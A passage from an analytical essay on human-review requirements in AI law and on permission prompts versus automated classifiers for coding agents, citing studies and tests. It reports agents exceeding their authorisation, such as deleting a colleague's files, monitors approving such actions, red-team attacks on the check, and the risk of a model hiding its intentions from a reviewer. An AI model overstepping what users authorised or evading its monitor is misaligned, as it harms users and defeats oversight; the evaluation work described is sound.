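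The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving the score more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

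An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law. It may also have no such tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters have enough say in decisions, or may still be looking for an auditor. A missing notice also proves little, because employers may send notices by email or post. An outsider can therefore count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the rest are in breach, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

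The study therefore does not show that 373 employers avoided an audit, or that any of them added a recruiter to avoid one. Employers also had a financial reason not to publish an audit, because it could help someone bring a discrimination case much more expensive than the theoretical maximum penalty, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year.

Employers' discretion may also have affected the published results. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the less favoured group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the comparison group's. Four-fifths is a common rule of thumb in US discrimination law. The tools may have been fair by that measure, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the figures but does not require a tool to reach 0.8.

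Enforcement relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. Rejected applicants would have struggled to complain, since they could not see whether a tool had scored their application or how much the recruiter relied on it.

### A reviewer in place of a label

The AI Act has a similar exemption for published text. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

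A local news site might publish 200 AI-written summaries of council meetings a day. If an editor reads them and the publisher accepts responsibility, the site can leave out the AI label. This exemption is sensible when the editor checks the summaries against the minutes, because readers then get a more reliable article and know who is responsible for mistakes. If the editor only skims the headlines, readers lose the warning and gain little accuracy.

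The article sets no minimum for the review and does not require the site to name the editor. A company can hold the editorial responsibility, so the exemption guarantees that someone can be sued, but not that the person who made the decision can be identified. The label is a modest protection anyway, because it doesn't correct errors and readers may ignore it.

### California's definition and the EU's high-risk categories

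California's privacy agency, the CPPA, first proposed rules that also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions, so adding a human reviewer would have been a much less reliable way to avoid them. In February 2025 the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the right to opt out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. Other critics feared the definition of covered technology could include spreadsheets and calculators, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

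The agency narrowed the rules to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, but it also defined human involvement. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, sets out, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

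A manager who glances at a red score and clicks "reject" would fail the second condition. The definition is stricter than requiring a human signature, but it does not specify how long the review should take or how many errors the reviewer should catch. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there is little evidence yet of how they will respond. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, tells readers that if people are sufficiently involved, an organisation can use these tools without triggering the definition and so avoid "burdensome compliance activities".

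The AI Act's high-risk rules mostly avoid this problem because they classify systems by purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) follow the Act in classifying recruitment software by its use. Adding a recruiter who approves the output does not change that use, so the system stays in the same class.

The Act has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning. The exception never applies to an Annex III system that profiles people, so most software that scores job applicants does not qualify. The May text was a draft for consultation, so the Commission's final interpretation may differ.

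### What an outsider can check

| Rule | What takes a firm outside it | What an applicant or reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person takes a real part in the decision | The decision, perhaps with a name on it |
| UK Article 22A | Meaningful human involvement in that decision | The same |
| New York's Local Law 144 | The tool's score is not the main factor and does not overrule others | Whether the employer has published an audit |
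| California's rules | A reviewer meets the three conditions | The decision, and any notice the firm gives |
| AI Act text label | Human review and editorial responsibility | Whether the text has a label |
| AI Act high-risk class | A reviewer alone is not enough | What the provider sells the system for |

Outsiders can sometimes show that no human was involved in a decision. If an employer rejects a detailed application eight seconds after receiving it, nobody read it. But outsiders can almost never confirm that a human was involved, because a rejection that arrives two days later may have been automated and held in a queue.

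A regulator with access to the employer's systems can see which applications the manager opened, for how long, and how often the manager departed from the score. It can also compare how the manager treated candidates at the top and bottom of the ranking, which is where the ICO found a difference. These records are better evidence of attention than of judgment, so the regulator would still need to plant errors and measure how many the reviewers catch.

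"Meaningful involvement" is therefore a workable test when a regulator inspects firms, but a poor one when enforcement depends on complaints from applicants. New York could have made compliance with its law easier to check by requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to say so publicly and explain why it considers itself exempt. Employers could still exaggerate their recruiters' role, but the city would know which employers to inspect.

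## How shifting blame to a reviewer changes what developers build

A firm that adds a human reviewer so that the rules on automated decisions don't apply may also gain someone to blame if the system later causes harm. When part of the cost of an accident shifts to the reviewer or the reviewer's employer, the developer has less reason to pay for safeguards that would prevent it.

### The moral crumple zone

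*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects the technology by taking the blame when a largely automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angle, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning resumed. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus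 already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Aviation rules helped put the pilots in that position. In the United States the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this. Certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The manufacturer does not have to show that someone who has spent hours watching a screen can recover the aircraft in that time. Elish nonetheless accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

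Operators do not always take the blame, and blaming them seems to work best before anyone has investigated properly. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A technician's rapid typing set off the fault, but plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the machine. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts that Boeing initially blamed the pilots for two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in the flight-control software, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge.

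Elish's article is about public blame, not legal liability. The related term "liability sponge", which Crootof and colleagues credit to a 2015 paper by Elish and Tim Hwang, covers both. It describes a human who bears the consequences of a failure, including damages and professional sanctions, sometimes without having had any real power to prevent it.

Public blame and financial liability can fall on different parties. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls the driver a liability sponge, because prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The settlement still cost Uber money, and a firm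 that pays for its accidents has a financial reason to prevent them, even if someone else is prosecuted.

### Nine roles for the human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a law might require a human in the loop:

- to correct errors, including bias;
- to take over or stop the system when it fails;
- to give reasons for decisions;
- to protect the dignity of the people affected;
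- to be accountable for the result;
- to stand as proof that somebody has done something about the risk;
- to slow the system down;
- to preserve a job;
- to help people use the software.

The powers a reviewer needs depend on the role. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who gives reasons must understand the system but need not be able to overrule it. A liability sponge, who is there to take the blame, may need no more than a "powerless presence". A developer who wants only a liability sponge can therefore add a simple approval step without making anyone safer.

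Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what role they intend the human reviewer to play, or at least to require designers to state it. A designer who justifies the role well could receive lighter scrutiny, and one who misdescribes it could face fines or a presumption of bad faith. The group suspects few designers would admit to wanting a "liability sponge", a person who is there to absorb legal liability.

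Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, makes a similar argument about civil servants who work with AI. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her view that these civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions without the time or understanding to influence them, which sets them up for failure. She thinks people are poor at checking an algorithm's accuracy but good at listening to the people it affects. She also warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to cut other safeguards.

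### An invented example of the developer's choice

In this invented example, a developer sells an agent that adjusts hotels' hot-water systems to save energy. Each year there is a 10% chance that one of its settings scalds guests, causing €1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is €100,000 a year, and the developer is initially liable for all of it.

The developer can buy a safeguard, an automated check that blocks dangerous settings. It costs €30,000 a year and halves the chance of an accident. The developer can also add an approval gate, which costs €10,000 a year and requires the hotel's duty manager to approve each change. The manager approves nearly everything, so the chance of an accident falls only to 9.5%, but the gate moves 60% of the liability to others, mainly the hotel.

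| The developer buys | Yearly chance of an accident | Developer's own expected cost | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Safeguard only | 5% | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Gate only | 9.5% | €48,000 | €105,000 |
| Both | 4.75% | €59,000 | €87,500 |

With the gate alone, the expected harm is €95,000. The developer bears 40% of that, or €38,000, and pays €10,000 for the gate. With both measures, the expected harm is €47,500. The developer bears €19,000 of that and pays €40,000 for the measures. The gate alone is therefore the cheapest option for the developer but the most expensive for everyone taken together. It costs more overall than doing nothing, because the gate costs €10,000 and prevents only €5,000 of harm.

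Once the gate is in place, the safeguard would cost €30,000 and prevent a further €47,500 of expected harm. The developer saves only its share of the €47,500, so it comes out ahead by adding the safeguard only if that share is more than about 63% (30,000 divided by 47,500). At 40%, the developer would spend €30,000 to save €19,000.

If the developer kept between 63% and 84% of the liability, it would buy both the gate and the safeguard. Above 84% it would keep only the safeguard, so in this example nobody would build the gate for safety.

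### What the example assumes

The manager in the example prevents only 5% of accidents. If the manager prevented more than 30%, the gate's total cost would fall below €80,000, making it a better choice than the safeguard for everyone. Real reviewers can do better than 5%. Crootof and colleagues describe software that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44% when a human reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is still terrible, but the reviewers probably removed many errors.

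The example also assumes that the hotel accepts its new liability without complaint. With the gate alone, others bear €57,000 of expected harm a year. A hotel that knew this would demand a lower price or offer to pay for the safeguard, which would save the two firms more than it cost. The developer would therefore still make the bad choice only if the hotel underestimated the risk or could not negotiate, or if some of the loss stayed with the injured guests. Those conditions are plausible when a small business buys software on standard terms. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability already distance the makers of AI products from the harm they cause.

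The incentive in the example applies mainly to developers whose customers do the reviewing. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a developer that uses its own staff as reviewers keeps the liability. The refund shop, which runs its own agent, would shift very little liability by having a clerk approve each refund.

A court might also refuse to shift 60% of the liability. Htin analyses human oversight with the Learned Hand formula, a test from US negligence law. Under its usual economic form, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The developer fails this test even with the gate in place, because it saved €30,000 but left €47,500 of harm unprevented. But a court could also find the hotel negligent, and would then have to divide the damages.

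Htin doubts that courts can apply the formula reliably to AI. If a hospital buys a system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, it is hard to say how thoroughly a reasonable doctor should check its results. Courts may then reason backwards from the accident and blame whoever failed to stop it.

Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, cites US scholarship finding that courts tend to hold the human in the loop liable for automated systems, rather than the company that designed or deployed them. Liability law is supposed to compensate victims and give those who can prevent harm a reason to do so. Botero Arcila argues that it fails at the second task if the company was better able to prevent the harm than the human in the loop.

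### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU is making it harder for developers to shift blame to a reviewer for some accidents. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, a court must presume the defect or the link, provided the victim shows that it is likely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists the directive among the laws that providers of agents must deal with. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

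For the hotel agent, the rule on third parties matters most. A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. A scalded guest could therefore claim the full loss from the developer even though the duty manager approved the setting, and the developer's contract with the hotel could not reduce that claim. The developer could still try to recover part of the money from the hotel under national law, so the gate would keep some financial value, but much less than an automatic 60% discount.

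The guest would have to show that the agent was defective. The developer might reply that its design was safe because a manager had to approve every change. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so evidence that duty managers approve nearly everything would undermine that defence.

The directive leaves two large gaps. First, compensation can fall if the injured person was partly at fault, so an approval request may still protect a developer when the person who clicks "approve" is the one injured. Second, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, so it does not help an applicant whom a recruitment agent wrongly rejected, or a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

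In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which Botero Arcila describes as covering all harms caused by AI, including violations of fundamental rights. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims outside the product rules therefore depend mostly on national laws that require proof of fault. An expert group that advised the Commission found that these laws tend to assume that the person operating a system fully controls it, an assumption that makes a gate valuable to a developer.

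### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316 addresses a different way of avoiding liability. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, which the bill added, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence the bill would leave available (California Legislature, 2025). The developer of the hotel agent can therefore argue in a Californian court that the hotel's manager approved the setting, though not that the agent acted on its own.

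The law may even make a review gate slightly more attractive, because it takes an argument away from developers who don't have one, and those who do can still blame the reviewer. This is an inference from the law's wording, and the lost argument may never have helped much in court.

Another California rule limits how much liability the developer could shift. If several defendants are at fault, an injured person can generally collect compensation for all economic losses, such as medical bills, from any one of them. But each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. A 60% shift is therefore more realistic for pain and suffering than for economic losses.

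### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

The example assumes the manager's behaviour doesn't change, but people who expect to answer for an accident may pay more attention. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Automation bias could lead them to miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or to follow the aid's advice when more reliable information contradicted it. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of this bias.

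This supports personal accountability, but the students had other information to check the aid against. A duty manager who sees only a proposed temperature and an "approve" button may worry more about an accident without becoming better at preventing one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such arrangements are often outside the human's control, and warns against making the human a scapegoat.

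The result may also be weaker for professionals. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

Blame can also make reviewers defensive. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates. A reviewer in this position might reasonably choose the decision that is easier to defend, which will often be to agree with the software.

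In the hotel example, accountability would have to get the manager to prevent 30% of accidents instead of 5% just to match the safeguard. Accountability is more promising for people who can change the design, such as the named executives in finance, because they can order safeguards themselves.

### Evidence from real design choices

The Uber crash is one case in which a human took the place of a safeguard. The test car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which was off while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites reporting that the Volvo would probably have stopped in time with that braking on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, Uber said it had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. Uber's stated reason had nothing to do with liability.

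The US Navy's response to a 2017 collision is closer to the pattern Elish describes. Ten sailors died when the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit another vessel. The destroyer's crew had transferred steering between stations without realising it, and the notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for the navigation system faced any known consequences. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. It later surveyed its crews and decided to replace the touchscreen controls with a physical wheel and throttles, so blaming the captain may have delayed a better design but did not prevent it.

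Some developers have avoided relying on a human backup. Google's self-driving car programme changed direction after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a driver in an emergency.

None of these cases measures how much safety is lost when a developer can shift liability to a reviewer. Elish and Htin reason mainly from accidents. Botero Arcila and, separately, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) analyse the incentives that liability rules create for producers and users, but do not measure how developers responded. The distortion in the hotel example is therefore a theoretical prediction supported by a few suggestive cases.

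Researchers could use the Product Liability Directive to test the prediction. Developers whose agents can injure people will find it harder to shift liability to a customer's reviewer, while those whose agents can cause only financial loss will see little change. If liability drives design, the first group should start spending more on safeguards relative to the second. Researchers would need to know what each developer spent before and after the directive, and insurers may be the only outsiders with those figures.

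## Human approval of coding-agent actions compared with automated checks

The hotel example used an invented figure, 5%, for the share of accidents the duty manager prevented, but real measurements exist for coding agents. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested people and an automated check on the same dangerous commands, and the people caught far fewer than the check did.

### From permission prompts to automated checks

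A coding agent runs commands on a developer's computer as well as writing code, so it can delete files or send data to the wrong place. A permission prompt is an approval gate that shows the developer a proposed command to allow or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode requires approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

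Suppose a developer tells the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work within a project. The agent proposes to delete some from the team's shared server, but the developer meant only the copies on their own machine. In manual mode, the developer has to notice the problem in the text of the command. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

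1. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since the developer can inspect the edits later.
2. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking.
3. If that judgment is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer has to decide.

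The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its way to approval.

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

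None of the laws covered so far specifically requires a person to approve a coding agent's commands, so Anthropic could stop asking for approval by default. A firm that has to prove that a person made the decision may have less freedom to do this.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study behind that change. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

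The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The approval gate alone would have let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the 116 that got past the automated check, and using both would have let through 110. On these numbers, a legal demand for human approval seriously reduces safety if it leads a firm to use a gate instead of the check, but makes little difference if the firm keeps the check and adds a gate.

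### What the reviewer adds

Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 of 1,053 commands (89.6%). Adding a reviewer to the check therefore raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points (six commands), while adding the check to a reviewer raises it by 76 points.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, and 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught 13.6% of the missed commands, or about 16. The commands that got past the software were therefore also harder for people to spot. In the refund shop, the reviewer caught 30% of what the software missed, which looks optimistic beside these results.

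Six is a small number, though, and the announcement does not report how many distinct commands there were. If many testers saw the same few commands, one or two hard ones could account for much of the overlap.

Testers also had to answer many prompts for each additional dangerous command they stopped. If each tester had answered 50 prompts, the group would have answered about 8,800 per additional command stopped. The number would probably be higher in real use, because every session in the study included a dangerous command and most real sessions presumably have none.

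### Approval fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

This is consistent with approval fatigue, though people who click quickly may also have been more common among those who reached 50 prompts. Either way, fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because most people approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. If every tester had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

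Developers' accounts of their own habits suggest only slightly more careful review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

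Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That could protect them from the worst mistakes even if they approve routine commands with little scrutiny. But the tester study suggests it often doesn't, because most people in it approved clearly dangerous commands.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve actions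 this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, although 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. Many of these approval steps and warnings therefore probably exist to prevent mistakes rather than to provide evidence to outsiders.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

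Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. But a low rejection rate can also be correct, because most requests are safe. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous commands, since the 3% they refuse could include all of them or none.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, in which a separate AI agent reviews actions outside the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the coding agent can work freely. In the paper's illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The coding agent finds a safer alternative to four of those, so a person has to deal with only three. The reviewer approves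 about 99% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do, yet it caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far.

Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they don't approve everything by habit. But a developer can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would recognise a dangerous one. Developers can also judge a plan partly by what they want, but they may need technical knowledge to judge a command's effects.

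The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence of reflexive approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing rules to allow some commands without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Human approval may therefore catch a smaller share of dangerous commands than a test of people answering prompts would suggest, because some of those commands never produce a prompt.

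### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

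Harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached at least that severity in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind is flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual and 72 automated sessions would then contain serious harm, so the automated sessions would have the higher rate instead. The true flagging rates could just as well favor auto mode.

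Users also chose their own mode. Developers working on a live database may have preferred manual approval because a mistake could do serious damage, which would raise the harm in manual sessions even if their reviews were as good as the automated checks. Auto mode may attract longer tasks with more chances for something to go wrong, which would raise the harm in auto sessions. Random assignment would have addressed both problems.

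### How the test setting affects human catch rates

The tester study avoids self-selection because Anthropic compared both methods on the same commands. But the testers were working in code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer who recognised the name of a customer database might have rejected the command. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

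Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when developers let it run. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This commercial interest is no reason to reject the 13.6% figure, but the choice of commands matters a lot. Auto mode has more than 20 rules against specific kinds of dangerous action, so a test made up of clearly dangerous commands suits it well.

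People have caught much more in other experiments, where bad requests were more common and the prompts were easier to understand:

- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.
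- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only, but the agent is about to send a file of raw invoice rows. A plain prompt gives a short description of the action, while the fullest version also includes the user's original instruction and the file's history.

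| Experiment | Requests the reviewer should refuse | Share that reviewers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Reviewers who see a bad request every minute or so have reason to keep looking, but a developer approving the fiftieth routine command does not. The experiments also differ in what counts as a mistake. In Yan's study, 88% of those who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the assigned task but hardly dangerous.

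The volunteers' results show that better information can make a large difference to the same kind of decision. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt, compared with 16 with the plain one, and reviewers refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take a developer almost half an hour.

Asking people to approve fewer actions may not be enough to help them block more bad ones. Yan also tested a version in which an AI model allowed eight safe actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, slightly fewer than those asked about all 18. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

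### When the user has not stated the limits

The automated check also makes mistakes, especially about what the user has authorised. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Used alone, its quick first stage would have missed 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

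Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, reported a stress test of auto mode. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) then used the same 128 tasks to test Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the check approves the deletion.

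The three products' checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. The checks blocked these actions at about the same rate as legitimate ones, so there was no good evidence that they could distinguish between the two. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the checks judge the same actions again:

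| Product | Bad actions approved, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here and 54% in the original run because the check returned different results for some of the same 24 actions. When the researchers reran the whole tasks with the limits stated from the start, none of the agents proposed a bad action in 384 attempts.

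Yang and colleagues did not test people on these tasks. A developer who asked for a clean-up would know whose files they meant, which is information the software could not have. A human reviewer might therefore add more here than in the tester study, which used commands that anyone with the right technical knowledge could recognise as dangerous.

The developer could also supply that knowledge by stating the limits before the agent starts, though not everyone will do so. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants could set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about a bad action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

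No independent team appears to have repeated the tester study, but Anthropic commissioned outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic find and fix weaknesses, which reduced the check's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to take over the agent succeeded in auto mode. The check contributed little to that result, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

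In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts but wants more outside confirmation. Willison is also uneasy that the check missed 11% of dangerous commands, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### High-stakes production changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it said that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues warn that their automated reviewer does not guarantee security and could miss a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions.

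This advice is compatible with the tester study, which measured how people handled a stream of routine prompts in someone else's code. An engineer who reviews one database change a week, knows the system, and will have to repair any damage could do much better.

High stakes alone do not seem to make people careful, however. Wu and colleagues found that the 65 developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved actions without close review more often than other developers. This was true for six of the seven types of action in the survey. A firm that follows Anthropic's advice would need to keep reviews few enough for engineers to do them properly.

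## Why people reviewing decisions about other people defer to the system

A developer reviewing a proposed command can see what it would do, but someone reviewing a refused insurance claim or a jobseeker's score may see only the result and has to learn about the person some other way. These reviewers may accept wrong decisions because they lack independent information or time, because their employer makes it hard or risky to disagree, or because they have lost the skill to judge. These causes often occur together, but a remedy for one may not address the others.

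### Reviewers without information of their own

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary, and one of its doctors signed the refusal. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors signed such refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

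Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the treatment on the bill with a list of diagnoses that justify it. Cigna pays automatically if they match and sends the claim to a doctor if they don't. A doctor who sees only a mismatch between two codes can't tell whether the patient needed the treatment.

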